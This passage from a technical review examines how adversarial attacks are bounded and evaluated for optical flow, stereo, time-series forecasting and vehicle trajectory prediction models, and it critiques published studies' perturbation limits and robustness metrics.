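A search tries only some of the perturbations in the feasible set, so the worst error it finds can equal D(ε) but never exceed it. In the example above, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.40 are all lower bounds on 0.60.

Schmalfuss and colleagues explain the same limit through the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard. Attacks give a lower bound on it, while an upper bound requires mathematical analysis of the particular architecture. Ruling out a worse perturbation than the one an attack finds requires a proof of stability.

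The gap between the search result and D(ε) can also differ between models, which makes rankings unreliable. A defence that disrupts the search looks like one that makes the network more stable. Balda and colleagues cite a study that broke seven of nine defences that were presented at one conference in 2018 and were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Defences for motion and stereo networks may have the same weakness, since Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) note in *RobustSpring* that specialised optimisation can overcome them.

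### An attack designed for optical flow

By 2022 there were two attacks designed for optical flow networks, which predict the motion of every pixel between two video frames. In 2019, Ranjan and colleagues pasted a colourful circular patch into both frames. According to *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, the patch caused large errors even far from it and also worked when printed and placed in a real scene. Conventional flow methods that don't use neural networks were not vulnerable. The other attack, by Schrodi and colleagues, applied I-FGSM to the whole image.

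Schmalfuss and colleagues considered both the patch attack and I-FGSM too weak to measure robustness. The patch has to work at any position and rotation, which weakens it. I-FGSM reaches the bound only on its last step, if at all, so it has no steps left to improve the perturbation there. Schmalfuss and colleagues designed the Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA) to do as much damage as possible within a bound, whether or not anyone could carry it out in the real world.

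PCFA is a white-box attack that solves a target problem. Let x hold the colour values of both frames, let f(x) be the predicted flow and let t be the flow that the attacker wants. The problem is

minimise the distance from f(x + δ) to t, subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√(2IC) and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]

where I is the number of pixels in a frame and C the number of colour channels, so that 2IC is the number of values the attacker can change. Dividing both sides of the bound by √(2IC) shows that ε limits the root mean square change per value. With ε = 0.005, the typical change is at most 0.5% of the colour range, whatever the size of the image. For two colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels, this allows an ℓ2 length of 2.7.

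The normalisation makes radii comparable between image sizes, but it doesn't limit the change to any single pixel. At ε = 0.005, an attacker could change 1% of the values by 0.05 each, or one value in 10,000 by 0.5. An ℓ∞ bound of 0.005 would rule out both changes.

To enforce the bound, PCFA adds a penalty to the distance:

μ · max(0, ‖δ‖₂ − ε√(2IC))

This penalty is zero inside the bound, whereas Meng and colleagues penalized the whole perturbation in their attack on brain signals. In the earlier example of x² at x = 1, no weight on the whole size made 0.1 the best perturbation, but any weight over 3.1 does so if the penalty applies only to the part of the size above 0.1. The evaluator therefore only has to make μ large enough, without tuning it for each model.

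Schmalfuss and colleagues compare squared lengths in their code because the length itself has no derivative at δ = 0. They run 20 steps of L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates curvature from recent gradients. Unlike a projection, a penalty doesn't guarantee that an unfinished search ends inside the bound, so it is worth checking the size of the final perturbation.

A change of variables keeps the colours valid. Instead of searching over δ, PCFA searches over a variable w that can take any value, and sets

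x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so the attack never has to clip a pixel. The method doesn't work when both frames must receive the same perturbation, because each w sets the final colour of a pixel in one frame, and the change needed to reach that colour depends on the frame.

Schmalfuss and colleagues measure attacks and networks separately. Both measures use the average endpoint error, which is the length of the difference between two motion vectors, averaged over all pixels:

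- attack strength is the error between the attacked flow and the target, so a smaller number means a stronger attack
- adversarial robustness is the error between the attacked flow and the original prediction (not the true motion, which would bring in accuracy), so a smaller number means a more robust network

### What the 2022 experiments found

The experiments covered the networks FlowNet2, SpyNet, PWCNet, and the more recent RAFT and GMA. The test frames came from KITTI, a set of driving scenes, and Sintel, an animated film.

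PCFA was used to attack RAFT on KITTI with ε = 0.005 and a target of no motion anywhere. It brought the prediction to within 3.54 pixels of the target, compared with 3.76 when clipping replaced the change of variables. Earlier flow attacks used a loss that compares only the directions of the motion vectors. That loss failed with this target because a vector of length zero has no direction. It left the prediction unchanged, 32.37 pixels from the target, so RAFT's original motion vectors must have averaged 32.37 pixels in length, and PCFA removed almost nine tenths of that motion.

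The choice of target limits how large a deviation a targeted attack can find. When Schmalfuss and colleagues used zero motion as the target, the attacked flow came within 3.54 pixels of it. The original flow was 32.37 pixels from zero, so the attack moved the prediction by at most 35.9 pixels. They also tried to reverse the motion, using the same radius and network. That target was 64.7 pixels from the original prediction, and the attacked flow came within 18.84 pixels of the target, so the prediction must have moved by at least 45.9 pixels. The zero-motion attack was therefore further from the worst-case deviation, even though it came closer to its target.

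PCFA was also stronger than I-FGSM. Schmalfuss and colleagues gave I-FGSM ten steps and compared the two at perturbation sizes ε from 0.0005 to 0.05. PCFA brought the flow closer to zero on all five networks at every size. With an average colour change of 5%, it could erase the predicted motion.

However, they measured both attacks by ℓ2 size, while I-FGSM works under an ℓ∞ bound and can't concentrate its changes on the most sensitive pixels. The comparison shows that PCFA searches better under an ℓ2 bound, but not which attack would do more damage under an ℓ∞ bound.

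Each of these perturbations was made for a single pair of frames. Schmalfuss and colleagues also trained universal perturbations, which use one pattern for every pair, and these were much weaker. On RAFT, they left the flow about 28.5 pixels from zero, compared with less than 4 for the best single-pair perturbations. Universal perturbations can be compared with the patch attack, which used a patch 102 pixels wide, because both use a fixed pattern and, by the researchers' estimate, alter a similar amount of information per frame. The comparison uses the average deviation from the original prediction on KITTI, in pixels.

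| Network | Patch | Universal PCFA |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 0.99 | 3.29 |
| SpyNet | 1.38 | 2.25 |
| PWCNet | 1.37 | 2.99 |
| RAFT | 0.76 | 3.52 |
| GMA | 0.95 | 3.81 |

PCFA caused larger deviations than the patch on every network (2.25 to 3.81 pixels, against 0.76 to 1.38). Schmalfuss and colleagues take this as support for their view that fewer constraints make an attack more effective. The networks also rank differently under the two attacks, so choosing between them requires knowing which kind of attack to expect. SpyNet is the most robust to PCFA and the least robust to the patch, and the reverse is true of RAFT and GMA.

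Even PCFA's figure for GMA is below the worst case. The universal perturbation trained on RAFT changed GMA's predictions by 3.95 pixels, more than the 3.81 pixels caused by the one trained on GMA itself. This is possible because the search on GMA optimized for zero predicted motion on the training frames, rather than for the largest deviation on the test frames.

The study's best-known result is that the more accurate networks were less robust. Schmalfuss and colleagues plotted each network's official accuracy score against its deviation under a zero-motion attack made for each pair of frames, with ε = 0.005. On both datasets, RAFT and GMA were accurate but not very robust, SpyNet was the most robust and the least accurate, and FlowNet2 and PWCNet were in between. The researchers interpreted this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

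Five networks are a small sample, and the choice of target may have produced part of the pattern. At this radius, the attack brought every network's flow on KITTI to within 5 pixels of zero. The measured deviation is therefore within 5 pixels of the average motion the network originally predicted, so a network that underestimates motion gets a better robustness score.

SpyNet seems to have been such a network. After a universal attack, its motion vectors averaged about 14 pixels, compared with about 28.5 for RAFT. Universal perturbations changed either network's predictions by only a few pixels, so SpyNet had probably predicted little more than half as much motion as RAFT before any attack.

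The universal attack was far from erasing the motion, so this problem affects its results less, and the networks rank in much the same order. But the differences are small. SpyNet's deviation of 2.25 pixels is smaller than RAFT's 3.52, but is larger when roughly estimated as a share of the motion each network originally predicted. Given this and the reversed order under the patch attack, the trade-off is a finding about one norm and one way of measuring deviation, in networks available in 2022.

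### Flow and stereo benchmarks since 2025

A later and larger benchmark, *FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025), tested 57 trained versions of optical flow networks on three datasets, using nine adversarial attacks and 23 common corruptions such as noise and blur. The methods with the best accuracy on standard benchmarks were consistently unreliable under attack and generalised poorly. As in the 2022 study, high accuracy did not bring robustness. This does not establish a trade-off, which would require less accurate methods to be more robust.

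*RobustSpring* tests models for optical flow, stereo (matching the pixels in a left and a right image) and scene flow (motion in three dimensions) on fixed corruptions instead of searching for a worst case. Oei and colleagues applied 20 corruptions, including blur, sensor noise, compression, rain and snow, to 2,000 frames of rendered stereo video. They measured how far each model's prediction moved from its prediction on the clean frames, as in PCFA.

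The benchmark has no norm or radius in the usual sense. Oei and colleagues start from the Lipschitz ratio, which divides the change in the prediction by the pixel difference between the clean and corrupted images. They then drop the denominator because, they argue, all the corruptions alter the images by a similar amount.

Oei and colleagues tuned each corruption to a similar strength using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. The threshold was 0.7 for most corruptions and 0.2 for noise, because SSIM is more sensitive to noise than to blur. Comparisons between models are fair because every model receives the same images. Comparisons between noise and blur are fair only if an SSIM of 0.2 for noise matches 0.7 for blur. They checked the chosen strengths in a study of how people perceived them.

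In an evaluation of nine optical flow models, two scene flow models and six stereo models, all were sensitive to image corruptions, and robustness varied widely with the type of corruption. If a model's output deviates little on these corrupted images, that is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker, who would look for perturbations that weather and cameras don't produce.

Oei and colleagues also describe accuracy and robustness as competing qualities. Besides the familiar example of a constant model, which is robust but inaccurate, they argue that an accurate model responds to any change in its input and so can't be robust. This is doubtful for many of the corruptions they use. They define optical flow as the true motion of the visible surfaces, and sensor noise or compression doesn't change that motion. A model that predicted the true motion on both the clean and the noisy frames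 would be perfectly accurate and stable. If the two qualities compete in practice, the cause must lie in how current networks work or how developers train them.

Accuracy and robustness may even increase together when models are tested on new datasets rather than attacks. Bauer (2025), in *On the Generalization of Optical Flow*, points out that a model's performance on one dataset is correlated with its performance on others, which makes it hard to tell whether a model handles unfamiliar data well or is just accurate in general. Fine-tuning makes this even harder, because it familiarises a model with the dataset on which researchers then test it.

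An average over pixels also doesn't show how harmful a deviation is. An average deviation of 3 pixels can come from 3 pixels everywhere, or from 300 pixels in the 1% of the image that shows a pedestrian and none elsewhere. In stereo, the harm also depends on how far away the object is. A stereo model predicts disparity, the shift of a point between the left and right images. Depth is the camera's focal length times the distance between the lenses, divided by the disparity.

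With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses half a metre apart, a disparity of 50 pixels means a depth of 10 metres. An attack that lowers the disparity by 1 pixel adds about 0.2 metres to the depth. At a disparity of 5 pixels, the depth is 100 metres, and the same 1-pixel change adds 25 metres. An evaluator who needs depth should therefore set the tolerance τ in metres and convert each predicted disparity to depth before measuring the deviation.

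## How should the bound be set for time series?

A forecasting model takes a window of recent measurements, such as the last 96 hourly readings of an electricity meter, and predicts the next ones. When a new reading arrives, the window moves forward one step and the model forecasts again.

The single radius used for images is poorly suited to time series. Pixels all share one range, but the range of a time series depends on what it measures, such as births per day or the output of a solar plant. An image attack can usually alter every pixel, whereas someone who tampers with a meter may have access to it only for some hours. Each reading also enters many successive forecasts, so changing it for one forecast changes it for the others.

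### Fitting the size limit to the series

Take a heat pump that is off for two hours, draws 4 kW for the next two, and then repeats the cycle. (The numbers are invented.) Its hourly readings have a mean of 2 kW, a standard deviation of 2 kW, a variance of 4 kW² and a range of 4 kW. With ε = 0.1, the largest change the attacker may make to a reading depends on what multiplies ε:

| Limit | Reading of 0 kW | Reading of 4 kW | Reading of 4 kW, if the data are in watts |
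|---|---|---|---|
| ε × variance | 0.4 kW | 0.4 kW | 400 kW |
| ε × standard deviation | 0.2 kW | 0.2 kW | 0.2 kW |
| ε × the reading itself | 0 | 0.4 kW | 0.4 kW |
| ε × range | 0.4 kW | 0.4 kW | 0.4 kW |

The variance rule comes from *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to try to make the bound consistent across series of different scales. The rule fails to do this because variance is in squared units. Multiplying every reading by c multiplies the variance by c², so the permitted change grows by a factor of c relative to the readings. If the pump's readings are recorded in watts, the attacker may change a reading by 400 kW, a hundred times the pump's maximum. If they are recorded in megawatts, the limit is only 0.4 W. The standard deviation is multiplied by c, just as the readings are, so a limit based on it stays at 0.2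 kW in any unit.

Zhang and colleagues published the study in May 2025 and revised it that December. The scaling rule and the results below come from the first version. The paper describes the perturbations as changes to raw inputs, but its search settings suggest that the data were on a smaller scale. The main attack took 300 steps of 0.05, which can change a reading by at most 15, and that would be negligible for a series in watts. If each window had a standard deviation of 1, its variance would also be 1 and the problem would disappear. Standardising the whole series wouldn't be enough, because the standard deviation could still differ between windows. A calm window with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, so its allowance relative to its own variation is half that of a window with a standard deviation of 1. For a volatile window with a standard deviation of 2, the relative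 allowance is twice that of a window with a standard deviation of 1.

The flaw matters less when comparing models on one dataset, since the same limit applies to all of them. But it means the study's radii have no definite physical size, and the same ε may represent a weak attacker on one dataset and a strong one on another.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, limit the change to 10% of each reading. This suits a meter whose error is proportional to what it measures. But it rules out any change to a reading of zero, so the attacker can't make a heat pump appear to run while it is off. The limit also depends on where the scale puts zero. A reading of 20 °C can change by 2 °C, but the same temperature recorded as 68 °F can change by 6.8 °F (3.8 °C), and recorded in kelvin it can change by 29 degrees. Many forecasting systems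 subtract the mean before the data reach the model. If the 10% limit applies after that step, the attacker can't change a reading equal to the mean, because it has become zero.

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) rescales the data so that the lowest value in an initial stretch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A radius of 0.05 is then 5% of that range. This limit doesn't depend on the data's unit or zero point, but a single outlier in the initial stretch can enlarge it. With one faulty reading of 40 kW, for example, a radius of 0.1 would let the attacker change the heat pump's readings by 4 kW instead of 0.4 kW.

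The standard deviation is the best general choice of the four, but it also has a weakness. It allows almost no perturbation of a series that hardly varies, even if the meter is easy to falsify. An evaluator who studies a single series can avoid all these rules by stating the limit in kilowatts.

### Limiting how many readings change

Zhang and colleagues combine a limit on size with a limit on number. If the window holds L readings and ρ is the share the attacker may change, the feasible set is

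‖δ‖₀ ≤ ρL and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ the scaled radius

With 128 readings and ρ = 0.25, the attacker may alter 32 of them. The ℓ∞ limit caps the size of each change, which an ℓ0 bound does not do.

The study lets the attacker change the latest 32 readings, because the forecasts proved most sensitive to readings near the end of the window and finding the most damaging 32 would mean comparing a huge number of combinations. This is a plausible attack for someone who has just gained access to a meter, but another set of 32 readings might do more damage than the study reports.

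One objective covers both targeted and untargeted attacks:

maximise σ · loss(f(x + δ), r)

For an untargeted attack, σ is +1 and the reference r is the original forecast, since the attacker doesn't know the future values. For a targeted attack, σ is −1 and r is a false forecast, which the attacker makes by multiplying the original forecast by a constant a and adding an amount that may change over time. Setting a = 2 doubles the forecast, setting a = −1 reverses its sign, and adding an amount that grows with each step makes it drift. The attacker can also shift just one part of the forecast.

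The study tested six foundation models, which are trained on series from many fields and can forecast new ones without further training. The eight datasets covered road traffic, cloud computing, electricity use, electrical transformers, retail sales, weather, solar power and births. The two main attacks were PGD and SimBA, a black-box method that tries one direction at a time and keeps a step if it helps the attack. The table gives the rise in forecast error as a multiple of the error before the attack, so 1 means the error doubled. Each range runs from the least to the most affected dataset.

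| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not run | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not run | 0.52 to 2.50 |

Zhang and colleagues didn't run PGD on the last two models because they convert readings into discrete categories, which blocks the gradient. The scores must compare forecasts with the actual outcomes, even though the search used the original forecast. Otherwise the figure for UniTS couldn't be negative, since an attack can't bring a forecast closer to the original forecast than it already was.

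TimesFM was the most affected model on every dataset under both attacks, which is good evidence that it is vulnerable. PGD figures for TimeMoE were low, but SimBA, which does not use the model's gradients, degraded its forecasts more on all eight datasets. PGD must therefore have missed worse perturbations, so its low figures are poor evidence that TimeMoE is robust. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE disrupts the gradient by routing inputs through different parts of the network.

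Dividing by the original error also distorts comparisons between datasets. Before the attack, TimesFM's average error was 0.36 times the average size of the actual values on solar power and 0.02 times on births. The relative rises under PGD were 48.79 and 30.28, which give attacked errors of roughly 18 and 0.6 on the same scale. The relative scores therefore make the two results look far more alike than they are.

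Each score is an average over 16 settings, with ε and ρ each set at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "even minimal perturbations" can change forecasts significantly, but these averages can't show that because they include attacks on every reading at ε = 1. On standardised data, that would equal a full standard deviation, which is as large as the ordinary variation in the series.

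In the targeted attacks, a score of 1 means that the forecast reached the target and 0 means that it came no closer. PGD moved TimesFM's forecasts 58% to 80% of the way to targets that scaled, flipped or tilted the whole forecast. Targets that changed only part of the forecast were harder to reach, and UniTS scored as low as −6.16, meaning its forecasts ended much further from the target than they began. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' reliance on smooth local patterns. But an attacker can always score 0 by leaving the input unchanged, so a negative score means that the search failed and is little evidence of what the bound permits.

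### One reading, many forecasts

If a model forecasts from a window of 96 readings that moves one step at a time, each reading appears in 96 consecutive windows. An evaluator who attacks each window separately may give the same reading 96 different false values. An attacker would have to rewrite the stored reading before every forecast to do this.

Su and colleagues require a single false value per reading. If vₜ is the reading at time t and pₜ is the change to it, the perturbation of the window that starts at time n must be

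δ = (pₙ, pₙ₊₁, …, pₙ₊₉₅), with |pₜ| ≤ 0.1 · |vₜ|

The next window uses pₙ₊₁ to pₙ₊₉₆, so the two windows share 95 changes. For data with several variables per time step, the same rule applies to each variable.

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, had already distinguished an attacker who perturbs each item once from one who can perturb it anew in every window. The second attacker is at least as strong, because they can repeat the same change in every window.

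Requiring the same change to a reading in every forecast can make an attack much weaker. Suppose a reading enters three forecasts, and raising it by one unit changes their errors by +3, −1 and −1. Separate attacks raise the reading for the first forecast and lower it for the other two, which adds 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 to the total error. With one shared change, the best attack raises the reading and adds only 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

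Su and colleagues search for the shared changes in ten steps. At each step, they calculate one gradient per window and sum the entries that belong to the same reading. They then move each reading in the direction of its sum, averaged with the sums from earlier steps (momentum), and clip the change to the 10% limit. This takes about as much computation as attacking each window separately, because the method reuses gradients that such an attack would calculate anyway.

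The experiments covered four forecasting models and three datasets, on electrical transformers, electricity use and road traffic. For comparison, Su and colleagues adapted earlier attacks by generating separate perturbations and choosing one at random for each reading. They also attacked one model, TimesNet, on the traffic data without the consistency constraint. The figures are the rise in TimesNet's mean squared error.

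| Attack | Separate changes in each window | One change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| MI-FGSM (I-FGSM with momentum) | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| ADJM (pushes the forecast up or down) | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| Summed gradients | not applicable | 15.5% |

The model, the data and the 10% limit are the same in both columns, so the fall from 105.3% to 15.5% between the best attacks is due to the constraint and to how well each method searches. The much larger falls for the earlier attacks are due in large part to the random choice. In the example with three forecasts, picking one of the separate changes at random lowers the reading two times out of three, and the total error then falls on average. This may be why several of the adapted attacks slightly improved another model's traffic forecasts.

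Across the four models, summed gradients raised the mean squared error by an average of 10.9% on the transformer data, 25.7% on electricity use and 9.5% on traffic. The best adapted attacks raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%. Perturbations made for one model and tried on the others raised it less, by averages of 2.1% to 8.0%.

These figures are lower bounds and may be loose. The printed formula for each step multiplies the sign of the summed gradient by vₜ instead of |vₜ|, so a negative reading moves in the wrong direction. This makes no difference for raw electricity use, which is never negative, but it would if the attack ran on data with the mean subtracted.

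The attacker is too strong in another respect, because it uses information that someone falsifying a meter in real time would not have. To choose pₜ, the method adds up gradients from every window that contains the reading, including windows that end 95 steps later. The loss also compares each forecast with the actual outcomes, another 96 steps ahead. The constraint stops the attacker from revising earlier readings but still lets it use future data, which fits tampering with an archive better than tampering with a live feed.

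### Choosing when to attack

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues study an attacker who has to act as the data arrive. The attacker knows the model but sees only a buffer of the most recent days of data, and attacks only a set share of time steps, such as 10%. The model is a small convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead.

The attacker decides when to attack using a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a chosen probability. At each time step, the attacker alters the input, using a gradient attack such as FGSM, only if the current interval is among the widest 10% of recent intervals. Because the comparison uses only recent intervals, the threshold adapts when demand becomes more or less volatile.

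The rule picks the moments when the model is least certain, since by the paper's own account the intervals widen in volatile periods and narrow in stable ones. Yet the paper describes these as moments when the model is confident. Many of them fall at peak demand, when an error may well do the most damage.

The experiments used minute-by-minute data from one household and from 25 homes in the Austin area of Texas. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report that the attack increases the prediction error by up to 2.42 times. That increase is relative to the error under an attack that doesn't select its time steps, not the error before any attack. The FGSM results for the Texas homes show why this distinction matters. They are root mean squared errors on the rescaled data, calculated only over the attacked time steps.

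| Radius | Selected moments | Unselected moments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.130 |
| 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 |

Tripling the radius adds 0.027 to the error at the selected moments and 0.063 at the others. Extending both trends linearly to a radius of zero gives errors of about 0.22 and 0.07 without an attack. This estimate is rough, since an attack's effect can rise quickly and then level off, but it suggests that most of the gap existed before the attack because the rule selects moments that are already hard to forecast. The clean error at the selected moments would confirm or rule this out, but the study doesn't report it.

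The selective attack was also harder to detect. On the single household, with FGSM at a radius of 0.05, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.369 to 0.165. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) According to Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, the detector still caught many of the attacks but raised more false alarms. One would expect this if volatile but genuine readings look like tampering.

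Kumar and colleagues instead limit the average size of the perturbation over the whole stream, so their attacker can make a larger change at a critical moment by making smaller ones earlier. With an average limit of 0.05, an attacker who leaves nine readings alone can change the tenth by 0.5. In the household experiments, an attacker who skips a time step does not get a larger radius later.

### What each attacker may do

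| | Zhang and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where changes are allowed | 25% to 100% of a window, by default the latest readings | every reading that isn't zero | inputs at a set share of time steps |
| Size limit per reading | 0.25 to 1 times the variance | 10% of the reading | 5% to 15% of the range in the initial data |
| Same false value in every forecast | not required | required | not required |
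| Later readings | not used | used | not used |

The third attacker's changes are also inconsistent over time. If the attack alters a whole input window and leaves the next one clean, the readings that appear in both windows revert to their true values. If the false values stayed in the buffer instead, they would also distort later forecasts, and the study's error measure would not include those errors because it covers only the attacked steps.

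These differences rule out direct comparisons between the studies. The results don't show that foundation models are more fragile, even though PGD raised TimesFM's error on solar data to about 50 times its original size and the summed-gradient attack raised TimesNet's error on traffic data by only 15.5%. The PGD attacker could make much larger changes and didn't have to keep them consistent, and the studies used different error measures and data. The gap between TimesFM and Moirai appeared on the same data under the same limits, so it reflects the models and how well the search works on each.

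The effect of window length is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues found that lengthening the window from 128 to 512 readings made the error under attack more than seven times as large, and they warn that long inputs give attackers more to target. But they altered half the readings at each length, so the number of altered readings rose from 64 to 256. Holding that number at 64 would show how much of the increase comes from the model rather than from the extra altered readings.

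Su and colleagues found the reverse: attacks on one model grew weaker as the window grew from 48 to 120 readings. They attribute this to the extra context making forecasts more stable. The consistency constraint could also explain it, because each false reading in a longer window must be used in more forecasts, whose gradients may point in different directions. Repeating the test with separate changes for each window would distinguish the two explanations.

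## How are perturbations kept physically possible?

When a model's input is a car's path, the attacker has to drive that path. A path can stay close to the original at every point and still be impossible to drive.

Take a car that moves in a straight line at constant speed while a sensor records its position every 0.1 seconds. (The numbers are invented.) An attacker shifts one position sideways by 0.5 metres and leaves the others alone. Three successive positions give the acceleration:

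acceleration = (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

where Δt is the time between recordings. At the shifted position, the sideways acceleration is 2 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 100 m/s², while a car on a dry road can manage roughly 10. A limit of one metre per position would allow this path. If the sensor recorded a position every 0.5 seconds instead, the same shift would need only 4 m/s², which a car can do. The same distance bound can therefore describe drivable paths in one dataset and impossible ones in another.

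The attacked models predict where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds, given where they have just been. A self-driving car uses these predictions to decide when to brake. The attacker changes the model's input by driving another car nearby, without needing to touch the victim's sensors, so the feasible set must contain only paths a car can follow.

### Limits taken from recorded driving

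*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), an early study of this attack, limited the change to each position to 1 metre. In its data, lanes are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane can shift 1 metre either way without leaving it.

They also limited the car's speed, its acceleration along and across its direction of travel, and how quickly each acceleration changed. Each value had to lie within three standard deviations of its mean in the test data. The check included three recorded positions on either side of the altered stretch, so that the false path joined the real one smoothly. The upper limits differed between the three datasets.

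| Dataset | Setting | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration along the path (m/s²) | Acceleration across it (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | city | 21.1 | 9.91 | 1.91 |
| NGSIM | motorway | 20.8 | 1.46 | 0.62 |
| nuScenes | city | 17.2 | 2.55 | 0.94 |

An attacker on Apolloscape may accelerate nearly seven times as hard as one on NGSIM. The NGSIM limit of 1.46 m/s² reflects normal traffic in that dataset rather than what a car can do, since cars on motorways can brake much harder. Limits based on normal traffic make sense for an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but they mean that results on different datasets apply to attackers with different constraints.

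### Shrinking a perturbation until it fits

If a perturbation δ breaks any limit, Zhang and colleagues scale it down to sδ, where s is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which sδ breaks none of them. The projection in projected gradient descent would instead move δ to the nearest allowed point.

Shrinking the whole perturbation to meet the limits can stop a search before it finds the largest error they allow. Suppose a perturbation has two entries, with limits of 0.1 on the first and 1 on the second, and raising either entry by one unit adds one unit to the error. Gradient steps from zero raise both entries equally. Once both reach 0.1, every further step breaks the first limit, and shrinking brings both entries back to 0.1, so the added error never exceeds 0.2. Projection would hold the first entry at 0.1 while the second rose to 1, for an added error of 1.1.

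The study may therefore have missed stronger attacks within the same limits. The rule also has no solution if the recorded path itself breaks a limit, which can happen because some real driving falls outside a range of three standard deviations.

### How far the predictions moved

Zhang and colleagues attacked three models, FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, on 100 scenes from each dataset. On nuScenes they also tested a version of Trajectron++ that uses a road map. They ran separate attacks to increase the average distance between predicted and recorded future positions, the distance at the last position, and the deviation to the left, right, front or rear.

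When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attacks raised the average error by 167% and the error at the last position by 150%. The predictions moved by an average of 2.03 metres sideways and 3.84 metres along the road. In 62.2% of attacks, the deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, or half a lane. The researchers chose this tolerance because a larger deviation would probably put the last predicted position in another lane.

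The count appears to include deviations along the road, for which half a lane's width (1.85 metres) has no special meaning. A car at 10 m/s covers that distance in less than 0.2 seconds. Smaller sideways deviations can also be dangerous. In one scene, changing the path by at most 0.5 metres increased the prediction's leftward deviation from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. The other car then seemed to be changing lanes, and the self-driving car's planning software would have braked at 12 m/s², beyond its limit for normal driving.

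On Apolloscape, the attacks raised the average error by 239% with the usual limit of 1 metre, and by 86%, more than a third as much, with a limit of 0.2 metres. Requiring one altered path to mislead every prediction over three seconds reduced the 239% rise to 142%. This constraint weakens the attack for the same reason as using one false value per meter reading.

Attacks that used only the model's outputs did about as well as those that used its gradients. On Apolloscape the attacker controls six positions, or 12 numbers, while an image attack may involve more than 100,000 numbers. A search without gradients therefore has far fewer possibilities to cover on Apolloscape than on images.

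Limiting individual values did not make the overall driving pattern ordinary, because the adversarial paths often switched between speeding up and slowing down. A detector that looked for high variance in acceleration caught 88% of these paths, but it also flagged 27% of normal paths, since some drivers also switch this way.

On nuScenes, the average error of Trajectron++ under attack was 31% lower with a map than without one. A map describes the road, which the attacker can't change by driving differently.

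### Perturbing the controls instead of the positions

An alternative is to perturb what the driver controls and compute the path from that. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) take this idea from a 2022 method by Cao and colleagues. At each time step, the attacker may alter the car's acceleration a and the curvature of its path κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. If the car has speed v and heading θ, then

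new speed = v + a · Δt

new heading = θ + v · κ · Δt

and the car travels at the new speed in the new direction until the next step. The attacker may change a by up to 2 m/s² and κ by up to 0.05 per metre. The altered acceleration must stay within the range seen in the dataset, and the altered curvature can't exceed 0.2 per metre, a turn with a radius of 5 metres.

Every path built this way follows the equations of motion, so the evaluator doesn't have to repair it afterwards. But the fixed limit on curvature still allows impossible turns at high speed, because sideways acceleration is v²κ, where v is speed and κ is curvature. At 5 m/s, a curvature of 0.2 per metre means 5 m/s², which is possible. At 10 m/s it means 20 m/s², about twice what tyres can hold. This may matter little for cars turning slowly at a junction, but a motorway test would need a limit that falls as speed rises.

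Small changes to the controls also add up. If a car at 10 m/s changes its curvature by 0.05 per metre for 0.1 seconds, its heading turns by about 3 degrees, and a second later it is half a metre to the side of its original path. Schumann and colleagues therefore also limit the distance d from that path to 0.9 metres, again to keep the car in its lane. They add the term −ln(0.9 − d) to the quantity that the search minimises. This term grows to infinity as d approaches 0.9, and the search halves any step that would take d past 0.9.

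This penalty keeps every path inside the bound, unlike an ordinary weighted penalty. It still discourages displacements well within the bound, so the search doesn't maximize error alone.

### Why the future path needs a limit too

Suppose a car at 8 m/s brakes as hard as it can, at 6 m/s², and stops after 5.3 metres. The attacker alters its past trajectory so that it reaches the same point at 9.5 m/s and needs 7.5 metres to stop. A model that predicts a stop after 7.5 metres is right, but an evaluator who compares the prediction with the originally recorded path counts an error of 2.2 metres.

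Perturbing a car's approach can also change the reference value. Schumann and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to turn left while appearing to go straight on. If the altered approach makes the turn impossible, the car really will go straight on, and a model that predicts this is correct. Their method therefore also perturbs the car's future controls and requires the resulting path to stay within 0.9 metres of the original route. The car may be earlier or later along that route, but it must still be able to carry out the same manoeuvre.

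The test used 1,024 left turns that 16 people made in a driving simulator, in front of or behind an oncoming self-driving car. Trajectron++ received 1.2 seconds of each turn and predicted the next 1.2 seconds, in 0.1-second steps. The figures below are averages for attacks designed to maximise the average error.

| What the attacker perturbs | Average error (m) | Acceleration needed (m/s²) | Largest displacement (m) |
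|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Positions | 4.045 | 53.4 | 0.77 |
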